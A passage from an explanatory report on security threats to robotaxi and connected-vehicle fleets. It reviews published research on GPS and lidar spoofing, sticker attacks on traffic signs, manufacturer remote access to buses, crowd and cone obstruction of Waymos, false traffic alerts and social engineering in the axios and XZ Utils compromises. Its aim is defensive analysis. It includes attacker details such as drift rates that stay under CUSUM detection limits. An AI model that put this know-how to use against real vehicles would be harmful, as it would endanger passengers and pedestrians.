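Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe a test of this on a drone typical of those police use. The drone hovered about 60 feet above the desert at White Sands Missile Range in the United States, with the transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals matched the genuine ones to within metres at the drone's antenna, so its measured position did not jump when the receiver began to follow them. The team then gradually changed the false signals to make the drone appear to rise. Its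 autopilot corrected the apparent climb by descending, while a safety pilot stood by to take over.

The drone was partly protected against false GPS signals because it took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height reported by GPS. However, its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, so a false speed was enough to force the drone down. A second sensor protects a vehicle only if false data from the first cannot affect the calculation in another way.

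The attackers controlled the drone only briefly. To steer it to a chosen place, they would have needed to know its true position to within metres at every moment and to predict how its autopilot would react. Shepard and colleagues thought making a drone crash was much easier.

They recommended adding digital signatures to civilian signals, and Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to sign their navigation messages. A signature proves that the message came from a satellite, but the receiver calculates its position from the message's arrival time, so an attacker can still cause an error by recording genuine signals and retransmitting them with a delay. Receivers can also measure signal strength to detect false signals, but this usually misses one that is only slightly stronger than the real signal. Or they can look for distortions where the two signals overlap, but reflections from buildings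 cause similar distortions. This would make the method less reliable for Larkline, whose cars drive among buildings all day.

### Slow drift and the cost of detecting it

A careful attacker can keep each error small enough to pass as noise. For example, a delivery drone might predict its position every second from its motion sensors and compare the prediction with the satellite position. It raises an alarm only if the two differ by more than 2 metres. Otherwise it accepts the satellite position and starts the next prediction from there. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by another 1.5 metres each second never triggers the alarm, and after five minutes the drone is 300 × 1.5 = 450 metres off course.

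The detector fails because it forgets each error as soon as it has checked it. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

new total = old total + this second's error − allowance for ordinary noise

The total never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a set limit. With an allowance of 1 metre and a limit of 5 metres, the same attack adds 0.5 metres to the total every second. The alarm sounds in the eleventh second, when the drone is 16.5 metres off course instead of 450.

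An attacker who knows the allowance can slow the drift to 0.9 metres a second, which keeps the total at zero and puts the drone 270 metres off course after five minutes. Halving the allowance to 0.5 metres would catch this attack in 13 seconds, but a gusty minute with ordinary errors of 0.6 metres would also set off the alarm. *QUADFormer* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks on four-rotor drones, notes that CUSUM tests can give false alarms when a drone manoeuvres hard.

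A test that rarely gives a false alarm will still give many if a computer runs it all day. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, a drone that checks every second will have one about every 17 minutes. In the design in *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* (2020), a drone that detects spoofing stops using GPS for control and relies on its motion sensors. Their errors grow with time, so a false alarm makes the drone's estimate of its position less accurate.

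Adding up errors can also miss attacks. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) simulated an attack on a four-rotor drone that used both a one-step test and a CUSUM test, which adds up errors over time. The drone ended up 10 metres from its destination, while its position estimate matched the planned route. Over 5,000 runs, both tests raised alarms about as often as they did without an attack. The simulation used idealised sensors, and 10 metres is far less than 450, but a drone that far off course could still hit a wall or fly over the wrong garden.

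Comparing the reported positions of drones in a swarm does not necessarily reveal satellite signal spoofing. If an attacker shifts every position by the same amount, the distances between the drones still look right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and uses "absolute anchors" as a defence. An anchor is a position check that does not depend on the satellite signal, such as matching a camera image to a map or having a person compare the drone's reported position with what its camera shows.

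Matching its lidar readings to a detailed street map gives a robotaxi a good way to locate itself, but an attacker can also interfere with lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser signals against three popular programs that locate a vehicle by lidar. In tests on real ground vehicles, all three had position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical traffic lane.

### Erasing a pedestrian from lidar at 60 km/h

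Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, using the same formula as the car key. An attacker can use a laser to imitate an echo, so that the lidar detects an object that isn't there, or to drown out the real echoes, so that it misses one that is. Until recently, researchers had shown this only from 15 metres away or less, on vehicles that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h.

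In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which greatly extended both limits. They built a roadside device that finds a moving lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. On a closed road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, up to 60 km/h, and counted how often the detection software missed the pedestrian.

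Two modern lidars were tested this way. One had pulse fingerprinting, which recognises the lidar's own pulses by the time between them. The table shows the share of lidar frames in which the software missed the pedestrian during an attack at 60 km/h, and the share in which it missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: without attack | No fingerprinting: with attack | Fingerprinting: without attack | Fingerprinting: with attack |
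|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about that distance to brake, not counting reaction time.

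The result for the other lidar is weaker than its success rates suggest. With the car moving, Sato and colleagues report a 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres and attribute the drop to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's signal. But the software missed the pedestrian just as often there without any attack, so the experiment shows no effect at the distance that matters most for braking. The attack clearly worked from farther away, and it removed all the measured points in the target area when the lidar was stationary.

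Manufacturers cannot easily make the fingerprint as strong as a digital signature. A more complex pattern needs more laser pulses, and the extra light could harm people's eyes. Using more of the available power for authentication would also shorten the lidar's range. Both fingerprinting and random pulse timing exist mainly to stop lidars interfering with each other, so their security benefit is partly accidental.

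Sato and colleagues also tested whether a false reading would change how a self-driving vehicle behaved, using a small vehicle that ran Autoware and had an older lidar. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. With the attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The 60 km/h tests measured only what the software detected, not how a vehicle reacted.

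Together, the two results do not prove that an attack can cause a high-speed crash. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks step by step to their physical effects, a hidden object leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies on lidar more than on its other sensors and the attack continues with little interruption at close range while the target moves. Larkline's cars also have cameras and radar, so an attacker might have to deceive those too. Sato and colleagues consider combining sensors helpful but far from sufficient, partly because current driverless cars rely so heavily on lidar. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, whose operator may have its own defences.

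A simpler defence is to detect the attack without working out what the lidar should have measured. The attack leaves an unusual scatter of random points, which software should be able to recognise, and the car can then slow down. This would usually prevent a serious crash, but an attacker who only wanted to stop Larkline's cars would still succeed.

Some attacks on lidar do not need a laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to add objects to lidar readings or remove them. Fingerprinting does not help, because the lidar receives its own pulses after a detour. In controlled experiments, the mirrors disrupted Autoware's object detection and triggered hazardous driving behaviour. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents a software defence that deletes the phantom points. This cannot restore an object that a mirror has hidden, because the lidar has no reading of that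 object.

### Sign attacks that failed in production cars

Cameras measure light without timing it, so attackers usually change how an object looks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used near-infrared light, which many cameras detect but people cannot see. The researchers drove towards an altered sign from 30 metres away, with a camera at the height of the rear-view mirror. The attack's success rate ranged from 80% to 99% across tests at 10 km/h and from 84% to 98% at 30 km/h. The researchers could not test higher speeds.

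An attack that works on a researcher's camera and image model may not work on a car on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera on four production cars. They developed the stickers on publicly available image models, as an attacker without access to a carmaker's software would have to. Using two types of sign and two image models, they tested 30 combinations three times each.

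Only two of the 30 worked (6.7%), whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacker had not seen. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs, so an attacker who chose that car and the right sticker would have had a reliable attack.

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in how the cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might recognise it. If it works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds at all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The car needs to recognise a fake sign only once, so an attack with a 10% chance at each of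 the ten moments succeeds about 65% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include the effect of stored signs, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. But stored signs cannot explain every attack that failed on the road, because the only car that did not store stop signs resisted all the attacks, and the car that the stickers fooled did store them. Differences between the carmakers' image models probably matter too.

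In the tests, the cars drove at only 5 mph, in bright sunshine on a car park roof. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it many chances to recognise a sign. At 30 mph it would have less than four seconds, so the stickers might work more often.

### Components that contain remote access

An attacker who alters a sensor before the operator installs it can later manipulate its output without overpowering its signals from the roadside. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) hid malware in a lidar unit and activated it from a distance with a coded signal. The malware could remove objects from the lidar's output or add a shape that detection software took for a person. It worked in drive-by trials at speeds of up to about 35 mph (56 km/h). The trials did not test how an attacker would get the malware into the unit, which is the difficult part of such an attack.

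A component can also contain a connection that its manufacturer installed openly for maintenance. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, checked two electric buses for such connections, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from VDL in the Netherlands. It tested them in underground mines inside a mountain, which cut off outside signals (Fortune, 2025). Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. This access used the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and included the control system for the battery and power supply. The manufacturer could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

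The test did not show that Yutong or anyone else had misused the connection, and Ruter does not report stopping a bus through it. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out of the bus. According to MTV Uutiset's Finnish report *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, the Norwegians concluded that nobody could use the link to steer a bus into an accident. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems were not as well concealed as one would expect of a secret means of disabling the bus.

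Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the communications unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that remote updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Part of this reply addresses a claim Ruter had not made, that someone could steer the bus remotely. Ruter had described access to the battery and power supply. The two accounts still conflict, because a bus without power cannot drive. A test in which engineers tried to cut the power through the SIM connection, with both sides watching, could settle the matter.

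The test also did not show that Chinese buses are less secure than European ones, because it compared a new bus that accepts remote updates with an older one that does not. European manufacturers also sell buses with remote updates. Ruter has stressed that its findings apply to connected vehicles in general, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, although Norway has since proposed limits on buying buses from countries such as China. The consultancy EY later assessed Chinese and European electric buses for Movia, the public transport agency for the Copenhagen region. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Asian manufacturers generally had lower standards.

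A similar dispute followed a 2026 Australian television programme about a BYD pickup, the Shark 6. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) says the firm's task was to simulate the remote access a manufacturer already has and show how someone could abuse it, not to break into the vehicle from outside. BYD objected that the tester had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to the headline of Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The objection would be serious if Fortify Labs had claimed to show how a stranger could get in. It matters less for a demonstration of what a manufacturer, or an intruder on its servers, could do, provided that the manufacturer's remote commands can reach the same wires.

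An operator can remove the SIM card, and some Finnish bus companies have already disconnected their Yutong buses from the network, MTV Uutiset reports. Those companies lose over-the-air security fixes and remote diagnostics, and losing the diagnostics may affect repairs under warranty. Ruter kept the connection but controls it. The Yutong bus has only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can block that route or delay incoming updates and inspect them first. This advantage may not last, because the next generation of buses will have more closely integrated systems that are harder to isolate. Ruter wants stricter requirements in place before those buses arrive.

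## Attacks through crowds, infrastructure, suppliers and public trust

Ruter can block its buses' internet connection, but it does not control the streets they use or the laws that bind their manufacturer. Attackers can exploit these dependencies without breaking into a vehicle. They can organise a crowd, disrupt shared infrastructure, act through a supplier or the state behind it, or turn the public against the service.

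### Ride requests, cones and blocked cars

In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old self-described tech prankster, gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco. At dusk they ordered Waymos at the same time. Nobody got in, and the cars drove off after about ten minutes, according to Vezess' *Poénnak gondolta, több tucat autóval okozott dugót* (2025). Walz called it a DDoS, after the attacks in which many computers send a website so many requests that it can't serve its real users. The motive seems to have been amusement, since SFist (2025) reports cheers whenever another car arrived.

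Each person paid a $5 no-show fee, so the stunt cost about $250. According to Walz, Waymo stopped serving about two blocks until the next morning. Fortune (2026) describes a pile-up that made the company disable rides. Waymo said that its service automatically detects crowding and limits nearby pick-ups and drop-offs, and that this prevented a bigger jam. The limit probably protected the rest of the city, but it also denied rides to people inside those two blocks, which is the aim of a denial-of-service attack. Losing service this way would matter much more outside a hospital than on a dead-end street.

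Waymo had more than 2,000 cars at the time, so 50 were a small part of its fleet, but 50 cars would be a twelfth of Larkline's. Larkline could cap the number of cars it dispatches to one street. It should also expect the same attack without a crowd, because someone with 50 stolen accounts could place the orders from anywhere.

Blocking a car takes fewer people. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, which the software treats as a construction hazard it must not pass. In Denver, Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to one man, who allegedly boxed its cars in with his own, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs. The cars were out of service for a time, and Waymo puts the cleaning at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. If one car needed cleaning after each of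 30 incidents, the total would be $24,000 to $60,000 for a fleet of just over 100 cars. Waymo sought charges in seven cases, but the district attorney considered it a civil matter and declined to file any.

Engineers cannot safely make the cars ignore cones. Waymo's June 2026 recall followed cases of cars driving into construction sites, and a car that gave cones less weight would do this more often. The same conflict between safety and preventing obstruction arises with people. A robotaxi will not move towards someone standing close to it, so anyone willing to stand there can hold it in place.

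SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) retells two such cases from The New York Times. In January a man in San Francisco punched the windows of an occupied Waymo for six minutes. Its three passengers called support, whose staff told them to stay inside. The car drove off only when the attacker had wandered far enough away. One passenger, Doug Fulop, has since stopped using Waymo at night. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a car and tried to open its doors. The passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the cameras were recording and a frightened driver might have pressed him to hand over his wallet.

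People sometimes obstruct robotaxis without being hostile to them. In spring 2026 up to 50 empty Waymos drove into a dead-end street in Atlanta between six and seven one morning, turned round and left. Residents with small children and pets complained to the company and to the state transport department without result, so they put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to the street. Eight cars then got stuck trying to turn round, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026). Waymo later apologised and said it had fixed the routing, but did not explain the cause. Whether or not the residents were in the right, they fit the definition of an attacker because they tried to make the cars do something the operator did not want.

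### How many stalled cars would freeze a city

An attacker who reached the cars' software could stop them across a whole city, whereas a crowd can block a street. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled such an attack on ordinary connected cars. They did not model how a hacker would get in. They assumed that the disabled cars all stop at once, wherever they are, and that other drivers keep steering around them where they can.

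Two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because no third car can then squeeze between them. If the cars are spread at random along a two-lane road, the chance of at least one such blockage is

chance of a blocked road = 1 − (1 − p)^(n²), with p = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

Here s is the 14 metres, L is the road's length, n is the number of stalled cars in each lane, and p is the chance that a given pair blocks the road. On a one-kilometre road, p is about 2.8%. Six stalled cars in each lane make 36 pairs, and the chance of a blockage is about 64%. With a third lane, three cars have to line up, and the chance falls to about 15%.

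The formula closely matched both the team's traffic simulations and car positions from recorded traffic, even though it treats the pairs as independent when they share cars. The number of cars still moving made little difference, whereas an ordinary jam grows as more drivers arrive.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan and checked which intersections could still reach one another.

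| Stalled cars per kilometre of lane | Effect on Manhattan in the model |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Small pockets lose their connection, but people can reach nearly every hospital and fire station |
| About 13 | The street network breaks into large separate pieces |
| More than about 20 | Almost every road is impassable |
| More than about 30 | Only the intersections that contain a hospital or fire station have access to one |

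Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about a tenth of what would fit on Manhattan's roads bumper to bumper, or 30% of the cars in moderate traffic. Each of the four largest carmakers had made roughly 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling one maker's cars in the rush hour would have a probability above 40% of splitting the city's road network into disconnected parts, and that disabling two makers' cars would raise it above 95%. The estimate appears to count every registered car of a make, including old ones with no internet connection, so it is more useful as a warning about the future than as an estimate for 2019.

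Other simplifications could make the model overestimate or underestimate the disruption. It covers only the immediate aftermath, before anyone has towed a car away or pushed it to the kerb. It also leaves out the queues that form behind each obstacle, which in a separate simulation slowed traffic even well below the threshold. No real event has tested the prediction, and New York's accident records show at most about 30 crashes at once, far too few to test it.

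Robotaxi fleets are also far too small to break up a large city's road network if their cars are evenly spread. In the model, 2,500 stalled cars in Manhattan left more than 95% of streets open, and the nearly 4,000 cars that Waymo recalled in June 2026 were spread over several cities. But in one random run, the 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Larkline's 600 cars could reach the critical density on about 46 kilometres of lane, enough for a small business district. The danger depends on how close together the cars are when they stop, so capping the number in one district would help against stoppages as well as pranks.

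The Wuhan outage of March 2026 shows that stopped cars can cause harm even at a much lower density. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, operates across 3,000 square kilometres of the city, according to FintecDaily, so a hundred stopped cars average one per 30 square kilometres. Yet Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) says one video appeared to show a collision on a highway. A model that measures only whether a road is passable does not capture this kind of harm.

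How quickly the operator can help also matters. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco blackout an "operational management failure", because too many cars needed assistance at once. He told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began.

Vivek and colleagues recommend dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks of equal size, an intrusion into one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city into disconnected parts. Larkline could run its fleet from two independent servers, so that a failure or intrusion on one would stop 300 cars instead of 600. This would not help if both groups installed the same faulty update at the same time. Enabling cars that lose their connection to reach the kerb would also help, since the model counts only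 cars that stop in a traffic lane.

### False traffic messages

An attacker may be able to block roads by misleading drivers, without disabling any cars. Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, tested this idea with surveys and a simulation of Chicago. They showed 3,301 people a text message from an unknown sender, "SMSAlert", that reported an accident and advised another route. Asked how likely they were to follow it on a scale from 0 to 10, 89% answered 6 or higher. Of 1,000 people shown a picture of a road-closure sign, 97% answered 6 or higher. Another 1,000 saw a message about a one-day sale at a department store, and half of them answered 6 or higher when asked how likely they were to go.

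Waniek and colleagues expected people to overstate their willingness to take another route, because saying so takes no effort. They ran the simulation with several rates of compliance to account for this. It covered one day, with more than five million car journeys and false alerts, each lasting 24 hours, about ten stretches of road. The simulated attacker chose the stretches that lay on the largest number of shortest routes, which requires a map but no traffic data.

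When half the drivers complied, 9.3% of journeys took longer and 7.3% became faster. Closing a road can speed up some journeys by moving other drivers out of the way. When the attacker chose the ten stretches at random, about 5.5% of journeys became slower and about 5.5% became faster. About 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer when a quarter of drivers complied, compared with about 29,300 when three quarters did. The larger number is still under 0.6% of the day's journeys, so most drivers would have an ordinary day even during this "city-scale disruption".

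The false sale had a more local effect. Journeys that did not pass within a kilometre of the shop were almost unaffected.

Waniek and colleagues also proved that finding the most damaging set of roads is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in reasonable time. This offers little protection, because an attacker can settle for a good set instead of the best one. A more serious limitation is that their simulated drivers took the shortest route and did not react to congestion. Drivers with live navigation would leave a crowded street, which might spread out the delays or move them elsewhere.

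False text messages do not redirect a robotaxi, but it can still get stuck in the traffic they cause. If Larkline's fleet server used a public traffic feed to choose routes, a false entry in the feed could also redirect all its cars at once, in effect a compliance rate of 100%. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) models an attacker who shortens the travel times displayed for routes through the busiest links. With an attack intensity of 0.3, a route that takes 20 minutes appears to take 14. The paper presents its model as a stylised upper bound and leaves out the defences a navigation company would have. Unlike the Chicago simulation, the model includes trust that changes from day to day. Drivers who notice that the guidance is wrong can stop following it, and a fleet server could do the same by comparing the displayed times with those its own cars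 record.

### Suppliers and the states behind them

A supplier can reach a vehicle through a connection it built in, such as the one Ruter found in its Yutong bus. The United States has responded to this risk with its Connected Vehicle Rule, which took effect on 17 March 2025 and applies to cars from model year 2027. The rule restricts systems linked to China or Russia that handle Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other wireless links or that drive the car, according to Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*. The government fears that these systems could allow spying or, in the case of driving systems, remote control.

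Carmakers can apply for a specific authorisation to make an otherwise prohibited sale, but must wait for a decision from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the scheme, before selling. The bureau also grants general authorisations for limited uses that it considers to pose no undue or unacceptable risk.

Security reviewers have good reason to examine ownership as well as code, including who controls future updates and who could force that party to act. An inspector can examine the software in a car today, but a manufacturer with remote access can replace it tomorrow with a new version that carries a valid signature. If a government can compel the manufacturer to send a harmful update, a clean inspection does not remove the danger.

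The refusal to authorise Polestar shows how hard it is to judge this from outside. On 25 June 2026 Polestar, which is majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely, announced that it could not sell cars in the United States from model year 2027, according to Mannes and Shepardson in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*. A month earlier, Volvo Cars (2026), which also belongs to Geely, announced that it had received a specific authorisation through a case-by-case process. Polestar told its dealers that the Polestar 3 shares its software and its South Carolina production line with Volvo's EX90, and that the Commerce Department had not explained its decision, as Kothari reports in *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*.

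If Polestar's description is right, neither the software nor the place of assembly explains why the two companies were treated differently. They might still differ in who can approve updates or in the conditions they accepted. Sweden's trade minister said he had worked closely with Volvo to meet the requirements, but that Polestar had not asked for the same help. A New Jersey dealer claims in a lawsuit that Polestar had been planning to leave for two years and used the ruling as an excuse. Polestar did not appeal. As of 1 December 2026 the reason for the refusal was still not public, so it is unclear from this case whether the rule identifies dangerous control or merely Chinese ownership.

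The refusal also leaves existing cars on the road. Polestar (2026) said it would continue to sell its American stock and support its customers. This is reasonable for people who already own one of the cars, but any connection that was dangerous before the refusal is still dangerous.

Country of origin is a poor measure of how well a vehicle resists outside attackers, as the attack on an American Jeep and EY's assessment of electric buses both suggest. The rule can also catch software written outside China. Ford needed authorisation for its Lincoln Nautilus because workers in China install software developed in the United States. The rule can still be justified as protection against a hostile manufacturer, which is a different goal from protection against outside attackers. But an operator who buys only from approved countries still has to test what it buys.

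Waymo has tried to separate its Chinese-built vehicles from the technology that drives and connects them. Its newest robotaxi, the Ojai, uses a body, battery and motors that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds in Ningbo. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*, Waymo says these "base vehicles" arrive without Chinese communication systems, and its engineers in Mesa, Arizona, then install the sensors, computers and radios. Transport Topics also reports that the imported platform contains no self-driving or connectivity technology. Waymo told California's public utilities regulator that the state's motor vehicle department had approved the platform for driverless use, but that approval was not a finding about Chinese access.

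The base vehicle has no radio of its own, so Zeekr cannot send it commands directly. This is a stronger barrier than Ruter's, which has to filter an existing connection. A chip in the battery or motor controllers could still, in principle, contain a hidden fault triggered by a date or a certain mileage, although such a fault would be difficult to plant and its maker could not cancel it. Waymo would have to inspect and test the components to rule this out. Political doubts remain in any case, and a US senator has publicly questioned the arrangement, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*.

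### When a loss of trust is a security failure

Driverless services need permits, and the officials who grant them pay attention to public opinion. After Wuhan residents protested in 2024 that Apollo Go would cost taxi drivers their jobs, Chinese regulators froze new permits for several months to calm them. Regulators froze new permits again after Baidu's 2026 outage, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which cites unnamed sources. The second freeze also kept Baidu's competitors from expanding, although WeRide and Pony AI said their existing services were running normally. China began granting permits again in July, San Vicente reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). An attacker might therefore be able to hold back the whole industry by disrupting only one company.

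But a service can also lose trust without an attack, and deserve to. One way to check whether the distrust is deserved is to imagine that people knew everything the operator knows. If they would then trust the service again, they had lost trust because of a false belief, but if they would still avoid it, their judgement is sound, at least on the evidence.

Suppose someone publishes a fabricated video of a Larkline car driving through a school crossing, and half the passengers delete the app. They would come back if they knew the full facts, so this is a successful attack, and Larkline should defend against it by keeping driving records that outsiders can verify. If an intruder instead stops 100 cars, the passengers who leave have correctly learned that an intruder can do this. The security failure is the break-in, and a publicity campaign to win passengers back before Larkline has fixed the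 vulnerability would make matters worse.

The Wuhan case is harder to judge because Baidu has not published the cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault could return. The service resumed in August in outlying districts, away from the busiest streets, which is a reasonable precaution whether or not the fault was an attack. FintecDaily reports that passengers in one of these districts faced long waits with no car available.

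People gave the TAS-S researchers reasons for distrust ranging from a lack of testing to lost jobs, and these call for different responses. Published test results could change the minds of people worried about bad weather or malfunctions. Fear of hacking is harder to address because operators have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, so passengers have to rely on an independent assessor. Security measures can't address a taxi driver's fear of losing income, and someone who rejects robotaxis for that reason may understand correctly how they work.

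Some distrust also comes from the burdens that operators place on others, rather than from disinformation. San Francisco's fire service complained in 2023 that robotaxis had blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2026 the American road safety regulator wrote to companies about cars that ignored flares and obstructed ambulances. Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that Austin recorded 99 emergency calls for sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and that only about 3% of them required a trip to hospital.

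Too much trust can also be a security failure. Most people in Waniek and colleagues' survey said they would obey a message whose sender they could not identify, and the attack depends on this willingness. Drivers need a quick way to check an alert, because if they learned to ignore all alerts, they would drive towards real accidents. Waniek and colleagues suggest asking drivers near the reported accident to confirm it. In 2021, Waze was the only common navigation app that offered this feature. An attacker with enough false accounts could try to confirm a false report, so the app would also need some evidence that the people answering are on that road.

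## Deceiving the people who build, run and use the system

The false alerts in the Chicago simulation could go to any driver, but an attacker who wants a login to Larkline's fleet server has to deceive one of the few people who can provide it. Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating someone into helping an attacker. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 motives for it, including money, revenge, espionage and fun. It describes a typical attack as a cycle in which the attacker gathers information, chooses a method, contacts the target, exploits a human weakness, and then compares the result with the original goal.

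### Two weeks to deceive a maintainer

In March 2026, attackers took over axios, a free code library that programs use to make web requests. People download it more than 100 million times a week, according to *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* (Wright, 2026). Open-source projects like this depend on maintainers, often unpaid, who approve or reject changes and publish new versions.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of the deception. He was a valuable target because his login could publish new versions. The attackers tailored their approach to him, posing as the founder of a real company and copying the founder's likeness and the company's branding. To gain his trust, they invited him to a workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service, where channels shared LinkedIn posts and the members seemed to include the company's staff and other open-source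 maintainers. They then held a Microsoft Teams video meeting with him, attended by what looked like a group of colleagues. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the missing item, which was malware that gave the attackers access to his computer.

All this took about two weeks. On 31 March, the attackers used his login to publish two malicious versions of axios. Users noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings, which the attackers deleted through his account. Another member of the project contacted npm, the registry that distributes the code, and npm removed both versions just under three hours after the first one appeared. People download axios an average of about 1.7 million times in that period, but many projects keep to an older version, so the attack probably affected far fewer computers.

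heise online's *Fake Teams Update* reports that the attackers probably belonged to the North Korean group UNC1069. They approached other maintainers in the same way. One of them, Burellier, declined to install the update and suggested rescheduling the call. The attackers removed him from the Slack workspaces and deleted the conversations, according to The Hacker News (2026). A real company would have lost little by meeting on another day, so his suggestion worked as a test, whether or not he meant it as one.

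### Two years to take over XZ Utils

An attacker can also earn trust by doing useful work. Many versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement on 29 October 2021. More followed, and they still look harmless, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

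In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was not being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. A "Dennis Ens" joined in the next month. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, then told him that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over part of the work. A week later Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer. The complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so both people were probably invented to pressure Collin.

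By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. The attack itself began in February 2024, when Tan hid a backdoor among files used to test the compression software. Many of these files had no ordinary source code, so nobody expected to be able to read them. A script that activated the backdoor was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the project's public code. On affected systems, the backdoor let an attacker run any command without logging in. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, then received messages under more unknown names urging it to adopt the new release.

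A developer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024, 29 months after Tan's first contribution. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. If it had reached the stable versions and Larkline's fleet server had run one of them, the attacker might have taken over the server without contacting anyone at Larkline.

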